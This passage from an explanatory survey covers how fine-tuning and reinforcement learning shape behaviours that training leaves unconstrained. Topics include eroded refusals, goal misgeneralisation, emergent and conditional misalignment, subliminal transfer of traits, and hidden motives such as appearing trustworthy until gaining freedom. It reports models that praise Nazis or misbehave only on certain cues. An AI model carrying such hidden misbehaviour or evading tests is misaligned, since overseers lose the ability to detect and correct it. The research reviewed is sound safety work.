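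Interpretability researchers sometimes identify the neurons behind a behaviour so that they can monitor or edit them. For these constructs, a list of neurons made 84 billion tokens into training would have been nearly useless by the end, and tests of the model's output would not have revealed the change.

A linear probe, a simple formula that combines the activity of many neurons, was more reliable. The median accuracy in recognising a construct was above 99% at each of the three trained checkpoints where Wilam tested one. Reading a pattern across many neurons therefore seems safer than relying on a fixed list, though both need rechecking after further training.

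The study covers one model and one training run, and other models may be more stable. Wilam cites work by Yao and colleagues on how the Pythia models make verbs agree with their subjects. The attention heads responsible kept changing after accuracy had settled, but the set of neurons involved shrank to a few dozen and then mostly stayed the same.

### Robustness that disappears within 100 batches

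Internal change can also destroy a behaviour. An adversarial attack on an image classifier alters a photograph slightly to make the classifier mislabel it. Adversarial training defends against this by training the classifier on attacked photographs. Strong attacks take many steps to calculate, so fast adversarial training uses a one-step attack. This sometimes leads to catastrophic overfitting, in which the classifier still resists the one-step attack but suddenly loses almost all resistance to stronger ones.

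Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a classifier's weights every 100 batches to observe catastrophic overfitting. Within one interval, accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered photographs rose from 73% to 80%.

Pan also kept a running average of the weights, and the averaged weights still resisted the ten-step attack. He then measured the classifier at points along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. Along such lines, robustness fell by 69 to 77%, but the training objective never varied by more than 7.5%.

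Training does almost nothing to reverse the change along such a nearly flat path, just as it does nothing to reverse a change in w1 − w2 in the two-feature model.

The collapse also made the one-step attack used in training ineffective. Its direction became perpendicular, on average, to that of a stronger attack, so the attacked photographs no longer exposed the classifier's weakness, and training on them was little different from training on ordinary photographs. An attack used for evaluation can also fail to reveal the collapse if it is too similar to the one used in training. Accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86% as robustness to the ten-step attack collapsed.

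The first photographs to fail were mostly those that the classifier had labelled with the least confidence beforehand. Photographs failed in a similar order in a second training run, so the pattern was not just chance.

Pan remedies the collapse by resetting the weights to their running average when robustness to the ten-step attack, measured on held-out photographs, falls more than 8 points below its best value. The average moves only 0.05% of the way towards the current weights with each batch. If the weights move to a new position and stay there, the average covers about 5% of the distance in 100 batches and 39% in 1,000, so the reset has to come soon after the collapse.

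In one run, a threshold of 8 points led to a final accuracy of 50.6% under a strong set of attacks. With a threshold of 10, the reset came one pass through the data later, when the average had already worsened, and the final accuracy was 7.9%.

The resets work only with certain training methods. Pan combined them with penalties that discourage the classifier from treating an original photograph and its attacked version differently. Without resets, two of four runs with these penalties collapsed, and with resets none of four did. (Four successes are still compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%.)

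Resets did not fix plain one-step training, the method that produced the fall from 44% to 11%. Pan explains that its weights keep moving in one direction and eventually shift the average too. Chance alone therefore doesn't explain the collapse, even though it hardly affects the training objective.

The remedy also depends on measuring resistance to the stronger attack, which training did not do. In one other run, even this measurement stayed high on the held-out photographs while robustness collapsed on the final test set.

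### Choices that have no right answer

Some untested choices are harmless, such as which digit a chatbot gives when asked for a random one. In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) tracked such choices through post-training. Post-training turns a pretrained language model into an assistant, first by fine-tuning it on example answers and then through preference training and reinforcement learning.

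Researchers gave the OLMo 2 and Tulu 3 models 15 tasks, such as picking a digit or rolling a die. For each task, they started the model's reply in 100 different ways, some formal and some playful, and collected 2,000 answers to each. The pretrained models' most common answers depended on the opening words. For example, a model might pick 7 most often after one opening and 1 after another.

After fine-tuning on example answers, the models gave nearly the same distribution of answers whatever the opening words were. This distribution resembled the one the pretrained model had produced with one particular opening. The later stages mostly sharpened its peaks.

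To measure this, Samanta and colleagues took the options that made up 90% of the original spread and tracked how often the model chose them. By the end of post-training, this share was about 1.43 times the pretrained average in OLMo 2 and 1.28 times in Tulu 3. For example, if the pretrained model had chosen these options 60% of the time, a 1.43-fold increase would bring the share to 86%.

Post-training thus seems to select among habits the model already has, as one would expect when the new training signal doesn't determine the choice. But Samanta and colleagues searched 100 candidates for the closest match, so they were likely to find some resemblance anyway. They also found a match for Tulu 3 in the pretrained OLMo 2, which suggests that different models pick up similar habits from text. Here too, though, they chose the closest candidate.

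Picking a number from 1 to 500 was an exception, because the models' answers didn't concentrate on the original peaks. Naming a random colour was another, because none of the 100 openings revealed a matching spread in the pretrained model. Samanta and colleagues instead used the average after the first stage of fine-tuning, and found that later stages sharpened its peaks. This shows that the colour choices settled early in post-training, but not that they came from pretraining.

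### Safety training that later training weakens

Customers often fine-tune a chat model on their own data, which may contain nothing about harmful requests. The new training then never tests the model's refusals, which makes them similar to the unused abilities of Lenski's bacteria. Plain gradient descent would change refusals only if they were tied to something else that the new training changes.

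In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, using five harmless datasets. In 84 of these versions, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

The type of data made a large difference. The table covers seven of the models, each fine-tuned three times per dataset with LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added weights.

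| Training data | Runs in which refusal weakened by at least 10 points |
|---|---|
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 21 of 21 |
| General instructions (Dolly) | 18 of 21 |
| Coding instructions (Code-Alpaca) | 15 of 21 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 3 of 21 |
| Medical questions (MedQA) | 0 of 21 |

For example, the original Llama-3.1-8B refused to explain how to rob a bank. After 200 training steps on Alpaca, it started to give a plan, but after 200 steps on GSM8K, it still refused. The three GSM8K runs that weakened refusal all used OLMo-2-13B.

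Findings on mathematics data conflict. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on GSM8K substantially weakened safety in two models, one of which was also Llama-3.1-8B. Whether a dataset is safe may therefore depend on the training recipe.

Cao and colleagues also tested whether the models still distinguished harmful from harmless requests. They trained linear probes on the original models and applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned ones. At the end of the request, the probes separated the two kinds of request about as well as before in all 138 models, so information about harmfulness was still present. The models with weakened refusals acted on this information less. Just before the answer began, they retained a median of only 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% in the others.

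A monitor that reads the end of the request might therefore keep working after such fine-tuning. It would be less reliable on unfamiliar material, because the probes were weaker on requests from other sources even before fine-tuning. The fine-tuning lasted only 200 steps, which is very short compared with the pretraining that Wilam studied.

### Why the erosion is mostly not drift

If random drift caused the erosion, it should be very slow. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) calculate that if fine-tuning moved a model's n weights in a random direction, on average d/n of the squared movement would fall along the d independent directions that affect safety. For a billion weights and 1,000 such directions, that is one part in a million.

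*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) describes earlier work in which moderate random changes to a model's weights left its safety intact, whereas fine-tuning weakened it.

The results of Cao and colleagues also look more like a correlated response. Much of the harm came early, as 9 of the eventual 22 points of extra compliance appeared in the first 25 of 200 steps. The harm also varied with the type of data and went in a consistent direction.

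A rise in harmful compliance is weak evidence on its own, because most of the models started with almost none and had little room to fall. Ministral-8B is a fairer test, since it complied with 24% of harmful requests before fine-tuning. Its rate rose to between 46% and 92% in all nine runs on instructions, but stayed between 22% and 28% in the six runs on mathematics and medicine.

Even with the same model and data, the amount of damage differed between random seeds by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26.

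Springer and colleagues propose how training on an unrelated task could change the weights that safety depends on. Suppose the new task initially depends only on a weight u, and safety depends on another weight v. At first, changing v does not help the new task, so training does not change it. But if the best value of v for the new task depends on u, training starts to change v once u has changed. Early in training, u changes in proportion to the training time t, so the gradient for v also grows in proportion to t, and the total change in v grows as t². If the harm to safety is proportional to the square of the change in v, it grows as t⁴, so doubling the training time multiplies the harm by 16.

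This proof relies on certain assumptions, and Springer and colleagues did not measure whether real models meet the main one, because doing so would take too much computation. They instead measured how much fine-tuning had changed the weights in directions that affect safe answers. In two small models, this measurement mostly distinguished dangerous datasets from safe ones when they trained all the weights, but not when they used LoRA.

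The timing is also hard to reconcile with the theory. If harm grew as t⁴ throughout, the first eighth of training would cause only about 1/4,000 of the final damage, but Cao and colleagues saw about 40% of it by then. This does not refute the theory, which covers only the start of training and defines harm differently. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) does report a slow start, in which a safety score fell from about 5 to 4. The score then dropped below 1, even though the weights were moving more slowly by then.

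The link may be how answers begin. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that the damage was concentrated in the final layers, and that refusals declined much more than accuracy on science questions, which fell by about 10%. But mathematics and medical data also train a model to start answering, and Cao and colleagues found that these data usually did little harm. They don't know why only some datasets do this harm, or whether the internal change they measured causes the loss of refusals.

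Freezing the weights that seem most important for safety is not enough to keep it from eroding. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) attributes this to safety information being spread over many directions in weight space.

A more direct remedy is to test safety again during later training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes evidence that mixing safe examples into harmful training data can keep a model's weights in the region where it remains safe.

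The training method can also help preserve a model's existing behaviour. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) found that models kept their safety behaviour under reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answers. The method it analyses limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new model's outputs and the original's. This limit counteracts drift from the original model, which the reward for correct answers does not do, but it acts directly only on the training prompts.

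## Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on ambiguous data

Researchers can also leave a behaviour unconstrained on purpose. They train a model on data that fit two rules equally well, then test it on inputs where the rules give different answers. In the two-feature model, the rules could be "return x1" and "return x2", which give 1 and 0 on the input (1, 0). Since the data fit both rules equally well, the inductive bias of the training process must be responsible if every run follows the same rule, and chance plays a part if some runs follow one rule and some the other.

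### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment of this kind uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a model to play it by reinforcement learning, with a reward only for getting the coin. The coin was at the far right of every training level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward.

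When the researchers moved the coin, the model still dodged obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation. The model's skills carry over to the new situation, but it acts as if it had a different goal from the one training rewarded. They consider this more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable system can do more damage in pursuit of the wrong goal.

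The score alone can hide the problem, because many coins lie in the model's path. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the trained model got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline. The difference could be because the trained model was better at avoiding monsters.

Langosco and colleagues then removed the ambiguity by placing the coin at random in some training levels. Doing so in just 2% of levels made the failure much rarer, and larger shares reduced it further. The 2% training set gave the model only a tiny incentive to seek the coin, since a model that ignored it would lose less than 1% of the total reward if it still hit 55% of randomly placed coins by accident.

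*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the model to seek them anywhere. But in a maze game where the reward was cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over quite a large region before the model stopped relying on its location. The number of counterexamples a developer needs therefore depends on the task.

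In another maze, the target was a yellow diagonal line. When tested with a yellow gem and a red line, the model chose the gem 89% of the time. The reward did not favour colour over shape. Langosco and colleagues report that each of their main results was consistent across random seeds, so these choices came mostly from inductive bias.

A model can also learn a proxy that doesn't match the reward perfectly. In a game that rewarded only opening chests, the training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the model often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

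### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task leaves a similar ambiguity. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The examples fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "behave badly". On questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

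Most answers were still harmless. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original study found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions its researchers had picked for their interesting results, and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and on 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and, as a control, another on secure code, because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. Then they had both copies complete 240 sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 completed this one with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described threatening the person with a gun after training on insecure code.

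Another model scored the completions from 0 to 10. The table gives the gap between the two copies for the five open models that showed a statistically significant effect with at least one of two seeds.

| Model | Parameters | Gap, first seed | Gap, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
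| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

GPT-4o showed the effect too, with a gap of 2.38. Across 13 models, larger ones tended to have larger gaps (a correlation of 0.67).

The choice of data mattered even more. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models they tested became misaligned. This is partly to be expected, because many of the 240 sentences concern harm and safety, which the medical examples directly involve. The insecure code provides much less information about how the model should complete those sentences.

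### When the broad change arrives

Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of each model during fine-tuning, which lasted about 40 steps. For each run that became misaligned, they looked for the last copy whose answers were not significantly worse than those of the model trained on secure code. On average, these copies had already learned 93% of the insecure-coding task. In five of the seven runs, stopping early avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the task performance, and in the other two it kept 75% and 87%.

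OpenAI fine-tunes GPT-4o on its own servers, and intermediate copies of the model were not available for the experiment. The alternative was to cut the learning rate to 3% of its default value, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

They conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long. The evidence for code supports this, with some reservations. A difference too small to be statistically significant can still be real. With medical advice, misalignment appeared after only about 39% of the task on average, and stopping early never both avoided it and kept 90% of the performance. The early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B also did about as badly as the fully trained one on adversarial prompts.

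In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested whether a different route through training could reach the same loss without the broad change in behaviour. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, some of which lowered the rate smoothly while others repeatedly raised and lowered it. They then searched for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better conduct than the other. The biggest advantage they found shrank steadily as they added test questions, as one would expect if it were mostly noise.

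This suggests that the broad solution is easy to reach by many routes, but the evidence covers only one model and one dataset. Zhang and colleagues also cite Soligo and colleagues, who found the broad solution more efficient and more stable than one confined to the training data's topic. If so, the inductive bias favours the broad rule, as it favoured "go right" in CoinRun.

The state of the model before fine-tuning also helps determine which questions it answers badly afterwards. Zhang and colleagues recorded the model's internal activity as it read each test question, before any harmful training. A simple formula based on this activity predicted 20 to 50% of the variation in how harmless its answers were after that training. The rest must depend partly on the training data, since different datasets made the model worse on different questions.

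Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, wrote harmful examples for every combination of three topics (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). When a model was fine-tuned on one combination, misconduct spread more to prompts with the same task than to prompts with the same topic. A model trained on bad medical tutoring would therefore be riskier as a sports tutor than as a summariser of medical texts. A developer who tests a model only on the topic of its training data could miss most of the misconduct.

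Good behaviour spread even more easily. When Askin and colleagues fine-tuned the misaligned models on good examples, almost any one of the 12 combinations brought the average rate of misconduct close to zero. That is encouraging, but the rate in some cases could still be much higher than the average.

### Misconduct that ordinary tests miss

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested common remedies for emergent misalignment and found that, after each one, models could still misbehave in contexts that resemble the harmful training data.

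One remedy is to dilute the harmful data with good data. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when the mix was 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the usual test questions were misaligned. When they added an instruction to format the answer as a string of Python code, the rate rose to 25.0%. With the same instruction and only 20% insecure code in the mix, the rate was still 22.3%.

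The cue can be a subject as well as a format. In another dataset, 20% of the examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The trained model gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

A second remedy is to train on good data afterwards. A GPT-4o model that had learned to write insecure code seemed aligned on the usual questions after training on 10,000 helpful conversations. With the Python format, it gave misaligned answers about ten times as often, though still only 0.41% of the time. This remedy worked much better than dilution but did not remove the misalignment completely.

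The third is inoculation prompting. During training, developers add an instruction that makes the bad behaviour expected, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", hoping the model won't behave badly without it. This reduced misconduct in ordinary tests. However, harmless instructions such as "You are a direct, honest assistant" could bring it back, although they didn't cause misconduct in the original model.

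The outcome also depended heavily on the seed. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples and inoculated with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When they later gave the models a similar instruction, "When roleplaying, be funny!", and asked for their names, some models never answered "Hitler" and others did up to 90% of the time.

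After the remedies, the behaviour appeared only in certain environments, like what biologists call a cryptic trait. Dubiński and colleagues knew which environments to try because they had chosen the harmful data themselves, but a developer whose data contain a few bad examples by accident would not know.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In all these experiments, the harmful behaviour had at least some connection with the training data. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pick up a trait from data that has no connection with it. They instructed a language model (the teacher) to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and filtered out anything that referred to the trait. When they fine-tuned a second copy of the model (the student) on the numbers, it developed a preference for owls too. They called this subliminal learning.

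Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, repeated the experiment with a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model and a preference for cats. The original model named the cat as its favourite animal in 3.1% of answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model with this preference, the student named the cat in 91.1% of answers. The rate was 2.9% when the numbers came from a teacher without the preference.

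Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why this can happen, and Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate it in a simple form. Suppose that teacher and student start from the same weights, and that acquiring the trait changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Let J be the table of slopes that gives how much each output the student will copy changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

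δ = η JᵀJΔ,

where η is the learning rate and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. To find out whether the student moves in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes weight by weight and add up the results:

Δ · δ = η ‖JΔ‖².

The right-hand side is a square, so it is never negative. For any inputs, the student's first step therefore cannot point away from the change that gave the teacher its trait. If the teacher acquired the trait through one small gradient step on some loss, the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged.

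In this calculation, the copied outputs can be unrelated to the trait as long as both depend on some of the same weights. Subliminal learning is therefore a correlated response, in which training a model on numbers can change its preference for animals.

In the two-feature model, the teacher and student both start with weights (0.5, 0.5), and the trait is a higher output on the input (1, 0). The teacher acquires the trait when its weights change to (0.7, 0.5). The student is trained only on the input (1, 1), for which the teacher now outputs 1.2. Training the student to match this output raises both its weights by 0.1. Its output on (1, 0) therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.6, halfway to the teacher's 0.7, although it was never trained on that input.

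A student that starts at (0.6, 0.8) has to lower both weights by 0.1 instead. Its output on (1, 0) falls from 0.6 to 0.5, away from the teacher's. If the teacher had acquired the trait by moving to (0.7, 0.3), its output on (1, 1) would not have changed, so a student with the same start would have learned nothing.

Experiments with small networks confirm that shared initial weights matter. Li and colleagues used networks with ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and some extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned the digits, while the student learned only to copy the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. The student then recognised 75.2% of real digits if it had started from the teacher's initial weights and 9.5%, about as good as guessing, if it had not.

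The theorem covers a single small step, but real training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, followed the whole of training in a similar network with 100 seeds. At each step, they compared the direction that would improve digit recognition with the direction training took. The two were almost perpendicular, but about 78% of the time they agreed slightly. This weak agreement added up to an average digit accuracy of 55%.

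When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each training step that improved digit recognition, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student copied the extra outputs just as well as before. The training signal therefore did not constrain digit recognition at all. Ordinary gradient descent still moved the student's digit recognition towards the teacher's in every run, though accuracy ranged from 26 to 76% depending on the random seed.

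Subliminal learning has limits. Zhang and Chen found that transfer weakens if the teacher has moved too far from the shared start. It also depends on which outputs the student copies. They trained networks to recognise both digits and clothing, then taught the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. Students that copied only its answers about digits picked up 41% of this error in a very small network and almost none in two convolutional networks, a type designed for images. (In simulated quantum networks, they picked up 95%.)

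In language models, the trait seems to pass from teacher to student as a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activity. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that instructing a model to love an animal has mostly the same effect as adding one such vector, and that the student learns to add a similar one. For four of the 16 animals they tested on a Qwen model, adding the vector did not change the model's stated favourite, and the student did not pick up those preferences either. Different models represent the same concept with different vectors, which explains why traits rarely pass between them.

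Blank and colleagues also found that the preference passed to the student with the Adam optimiser but not with plain gradient descent, because a few weights with very large gradients dominated the gradient descent updates. The theorem guarantees only the direction of the first step, not its size, so the choice of optimiser can determine whether a trait passes on at all.

A teacher model can pass on misconduct in the same way as a taste for cats. Askin and colleagues used a misaligned teacher to train students on harmless prompts. The students became misaligned even when they wrote all the text themselves and the teacher only supplied a probability for each word. Among students of the same teacher, the data affected how much misalignment they acquired, while the teacher determined which tasks and topics the misalignment affected most. Checking the training text for harmful content is therefore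 not enough if the model that produced or scored it is misaligned.

### The same fine-tuning after different earlier training

If the starting model has this much influence, developers might use it to determine behaviours that fine-tuning leaves unconstrained. In midtraining, for example, they continue pretraining on documents that describe the behaviour they want and the reasons for it, then fine-tune. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* with a made-up job in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages. The model can choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter with seven rules. They midtrained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. Then they fine-tuned all the models on the same 8,192 examples, in which following the charter and maximising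 profit led to the same choice.

Midtraining largely determined which motive the model followed when the two conflicted. A model midtrained on text about the charter followed the charter 90% of the time, and one midtrained on text about profit chose profit 92% of the time.

But as in CoinRun, a small share of unambiguous examples outweighed this strong prior tendency. Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that contradicted the midtraining. The charter model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model's rate fell to 46%. In conversation, the charter model still explained and endorsed the charter about as readily as before, so talking to it would not have revealed the change.

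Midtraining was also a weak substitute for examples of each rule. When fine-tuning demonstrated only five of the seven rules, charter documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. With reinforcement learning on the ambiguous task, the benefit of the charter documents shrank from 34 percentage points to 8. Some models that reasoned before answering quoted the charter but still chose profit.

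Developers also unintentionally influence the outcome by when they stop pretraining. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, applied the same insecure-code fine-tuning to copies of a model saved at different points in pretraining. Some copies became more misaligned and others slightly safer, with no steady trend.

Wen and colleagues saw similar jumps without any fine-tuning. In one test, the prompt gives three sums whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. The examples fit both "do the sum" and "count upwards". OLMo 3, with 32 billion parameters, got 81% of such questions right after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, none after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion. Its performance on ordinary benchmarks was stable throughout. Wen and colleagues think that general mechanisms compete with shallow ones for the model's limited capacity,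 and that the data in each stretch of pretraining may determine which prevail. In line with this, they showed that selecting the pretraining data can control and steady the jumps.

The arrangement of the pretraining data may also affect fine-tuning. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that, with sentences from an artificial rule system, fine-tuning worked better after an imbalanced curriculum than after a balanced one.

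### How much is chance

To separate the effects of chance in pretraining from those in fine-tuning, researchers have to repeat both many times. Yang and Park (2026) did this with a small transformer in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*. They pretrained it with 278 seeds on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, then fine-tuned every copy to calculate angles between lines joining cities. In the fine-tuning data, the cities in each question were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the test questions combined cities from both groups.

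The models' final pretraining losses were within 5% of one another, but their accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7 to 50%. Only 15 of the 278 models exceeded 30%. Low pretraining loss hardly helped identify them, since the tenth of models with the lowest loss included only two of the 15. Accuracy on the kind of question used in fine-tuning didn't help either, since the typical model got 89% of those right whether or not it could handle mixed ones.

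Yang and Park then fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models 14 times each. The order of the fine-tuning data made little difference except for models near the boundary between success and failure, so the result depended mostly on the pretrained model.

Whether a run turned out well was largely luck. Yang and Park paired the initial weights of each of ten runs with the data orders of the others, and neither the initial weights nor the data order of a good run reliably produced another good one. The outcome depended on the internal map of the cities that a run happened to form. Training a poor model to copy a good model's map raised its accuracy to about 28%, while training it to copy the good model's outputs left it at 7%.

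The split between chance and inductive bias depends on whether one starts from pretraining or from fine-tuning. When a company fine-tunes an existing model, inductive bias inherited from pretraining settles most of what the new data leave open, but part of that bias was itself the result of chance during pretraining. The best evidence for this role of chance comes from a very small model, and nobody has pretrained a leading model hundreds of times to see how much of the effect remains at that scale.

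Chance in fine-tuning seems to matter most when the competing solutions are almost equally easy to reach. In CoinRun, "go right" was much easier to learn than "get the coin", and the result was the same across seeds. The smallest models that Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned on insecure code showed almost no effect, and the largest chat model showed it with both seeds. Three models that were intermediate in size or had less prior safety training showed a significant effect with only one of the two seeds. Developers cannot tell from the loss whether their model is a borderline case, and a couple of reruns may not reveal it, since a behaviour that appears with half of all seeds will be absent from both of two runs a quarter of the time.

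## What good training behaviour says about a model's motives

Every training level in CoinRun fitted both "get the coin" and "go right", so researchers could tell the two goals apart only by moving the coin. A language model's good behaviour in training can fit many more motives. A coding assistant that passes its tests may be trying to write working code, to pass the tests, to earn reward, or to look trustworthy until it has more freedom. All four motives can produce the same code in training, but they lead to different behaviour when a test is faulty or when the assistant gains access to something valuable.

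*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) uses "motive" to mean a computation inside a model that favours whatever actions the model predicts will lead to a certain outcome. A motive in this sense doesn't require feelings. A model can have many motives, some of them active only in certain situations.

### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

Researchers in reward learning try to infer from an agent's behaviour which reward function it is maximising. A reward function gives a number to each step the agent can take. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed that more than one reward function can fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero for every step fits anything the agent does, because it makes all behaviour equally good.

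Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which reward functions remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data. Some of the differences between them are harmless. Doubling every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best, and neither does potential shaping. To apply it, choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, with zero for states in which the task is over, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a to

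R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount, the factor by which a reward loses value for each step of delay.

Suppose an assistant can send a report unchecked for a reward of 1, or check it for a reward of 0 and then send it for a reward of 4. With a discount of 0.9, checking first is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, so it is the better choice. Potential shaping gives each state a potential Φ and adds 0.9 × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to each reward. If Φ is 10 for a checked report and zero otherwise, the reward becomes 9 for checking and −6 for sending the checked report. Checking first is still worth 9 − 0.9 × 6 = 3.6, and sending the report unchecked is still worth 1. The new rewards seem to describe an assistant that loves checking and hates sending what it has checked, but the best behaviour is the same. Potential shaping preserves the best behaviour in every environment, much as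 swapping two neurons preserves a network's output on every input.

Other differences stay hidden only while the environment stays the same. Suppose an app can recommend a video or do nothing, and doing nothing earns 1. In training, half the videos teach the viewer something and half are merely funny. One reward function gives 4 for a video that teaches and 0 for a funny one, and another does the reverse. Under both, a recommendation is worth 2 on average, so the app should recommend. If nine videos in ten later turn out to be funny, a recommendation is worth 0.4 under the first function and 3.6 under the second. An app that maximizes the first function would then stop recommending, and one that maximizes the second would continue. The rewards for steps that are impossible in training can also take any value without affecting behaviour there. These differences are the counterpart of conditionally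 neutral changes.

Skalse and colleagues treat ambiguity about the reward function as harmless for a given purpose if every reward function that fits the data gives the same result. A model's behaviour in training can therefore be enough to predict what it will do in the same environment but not in a new one. Observing the model in several different environments reduces the number of reward functions that fit.

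### Bad values or bad reasoning

Real agents also make mistakes, which makes it even harder to infer their motives from their behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the agent's biases and errors. The paper is about machines that learn what people want, but its argument applies to any agent.

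Suppose a coding model fixes 95 of 100 bugs. At least four descriptions fit.

| What the model wants | How it chooses its actions |
|---|---|
| Working code | Well, except for five mistakes |
| Broken code | So badly that it usually achieves the opposite |
| Nothing | By fixed habits that ignore its wants |
| To do exactly what it did in each of the 100 cases | Perfectly |

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the odd descriptions can't be rejected as more complicated than the sensible one. Any description has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and the last two in the table contain almost nothing else, so they are about as short as a description can be. The "broken code" description is the sensible one with the reward function and the planner both reversed, which takes very little extra to specify. A preference for simplicity therefore tends to favour the last two descriptions,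 and it can't separate the sensible one from the "broken code" one.

The length of a description depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible description is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and claim the result only for "reasonable" languages, a term nobody has defined precisely.

The argument also assumes that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation. The four descriptions then give the same account of its conduct, but they differ on what would happen if the model became more capable. If further training removed reasoning errors without changing what a model wanted, one that wanted working code would fix all 100 bugs, and one that wanted broken code would fix none.

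People often agree about one another's motives, such as whether someone made an honest mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions about values and reasoning that they didn't get from observing behaviour. Knowledge of how an AI model was trained could supply some of the assumptions needed to judge its motives.

### The behavioural selection model

Mallen and Shlegeris start from the training process. They draw a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. For a coding model trained by reinforcement learning, a simplified version is

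actions → tests passed and score from a reward model → reward → influence in deployment → long-term effects.

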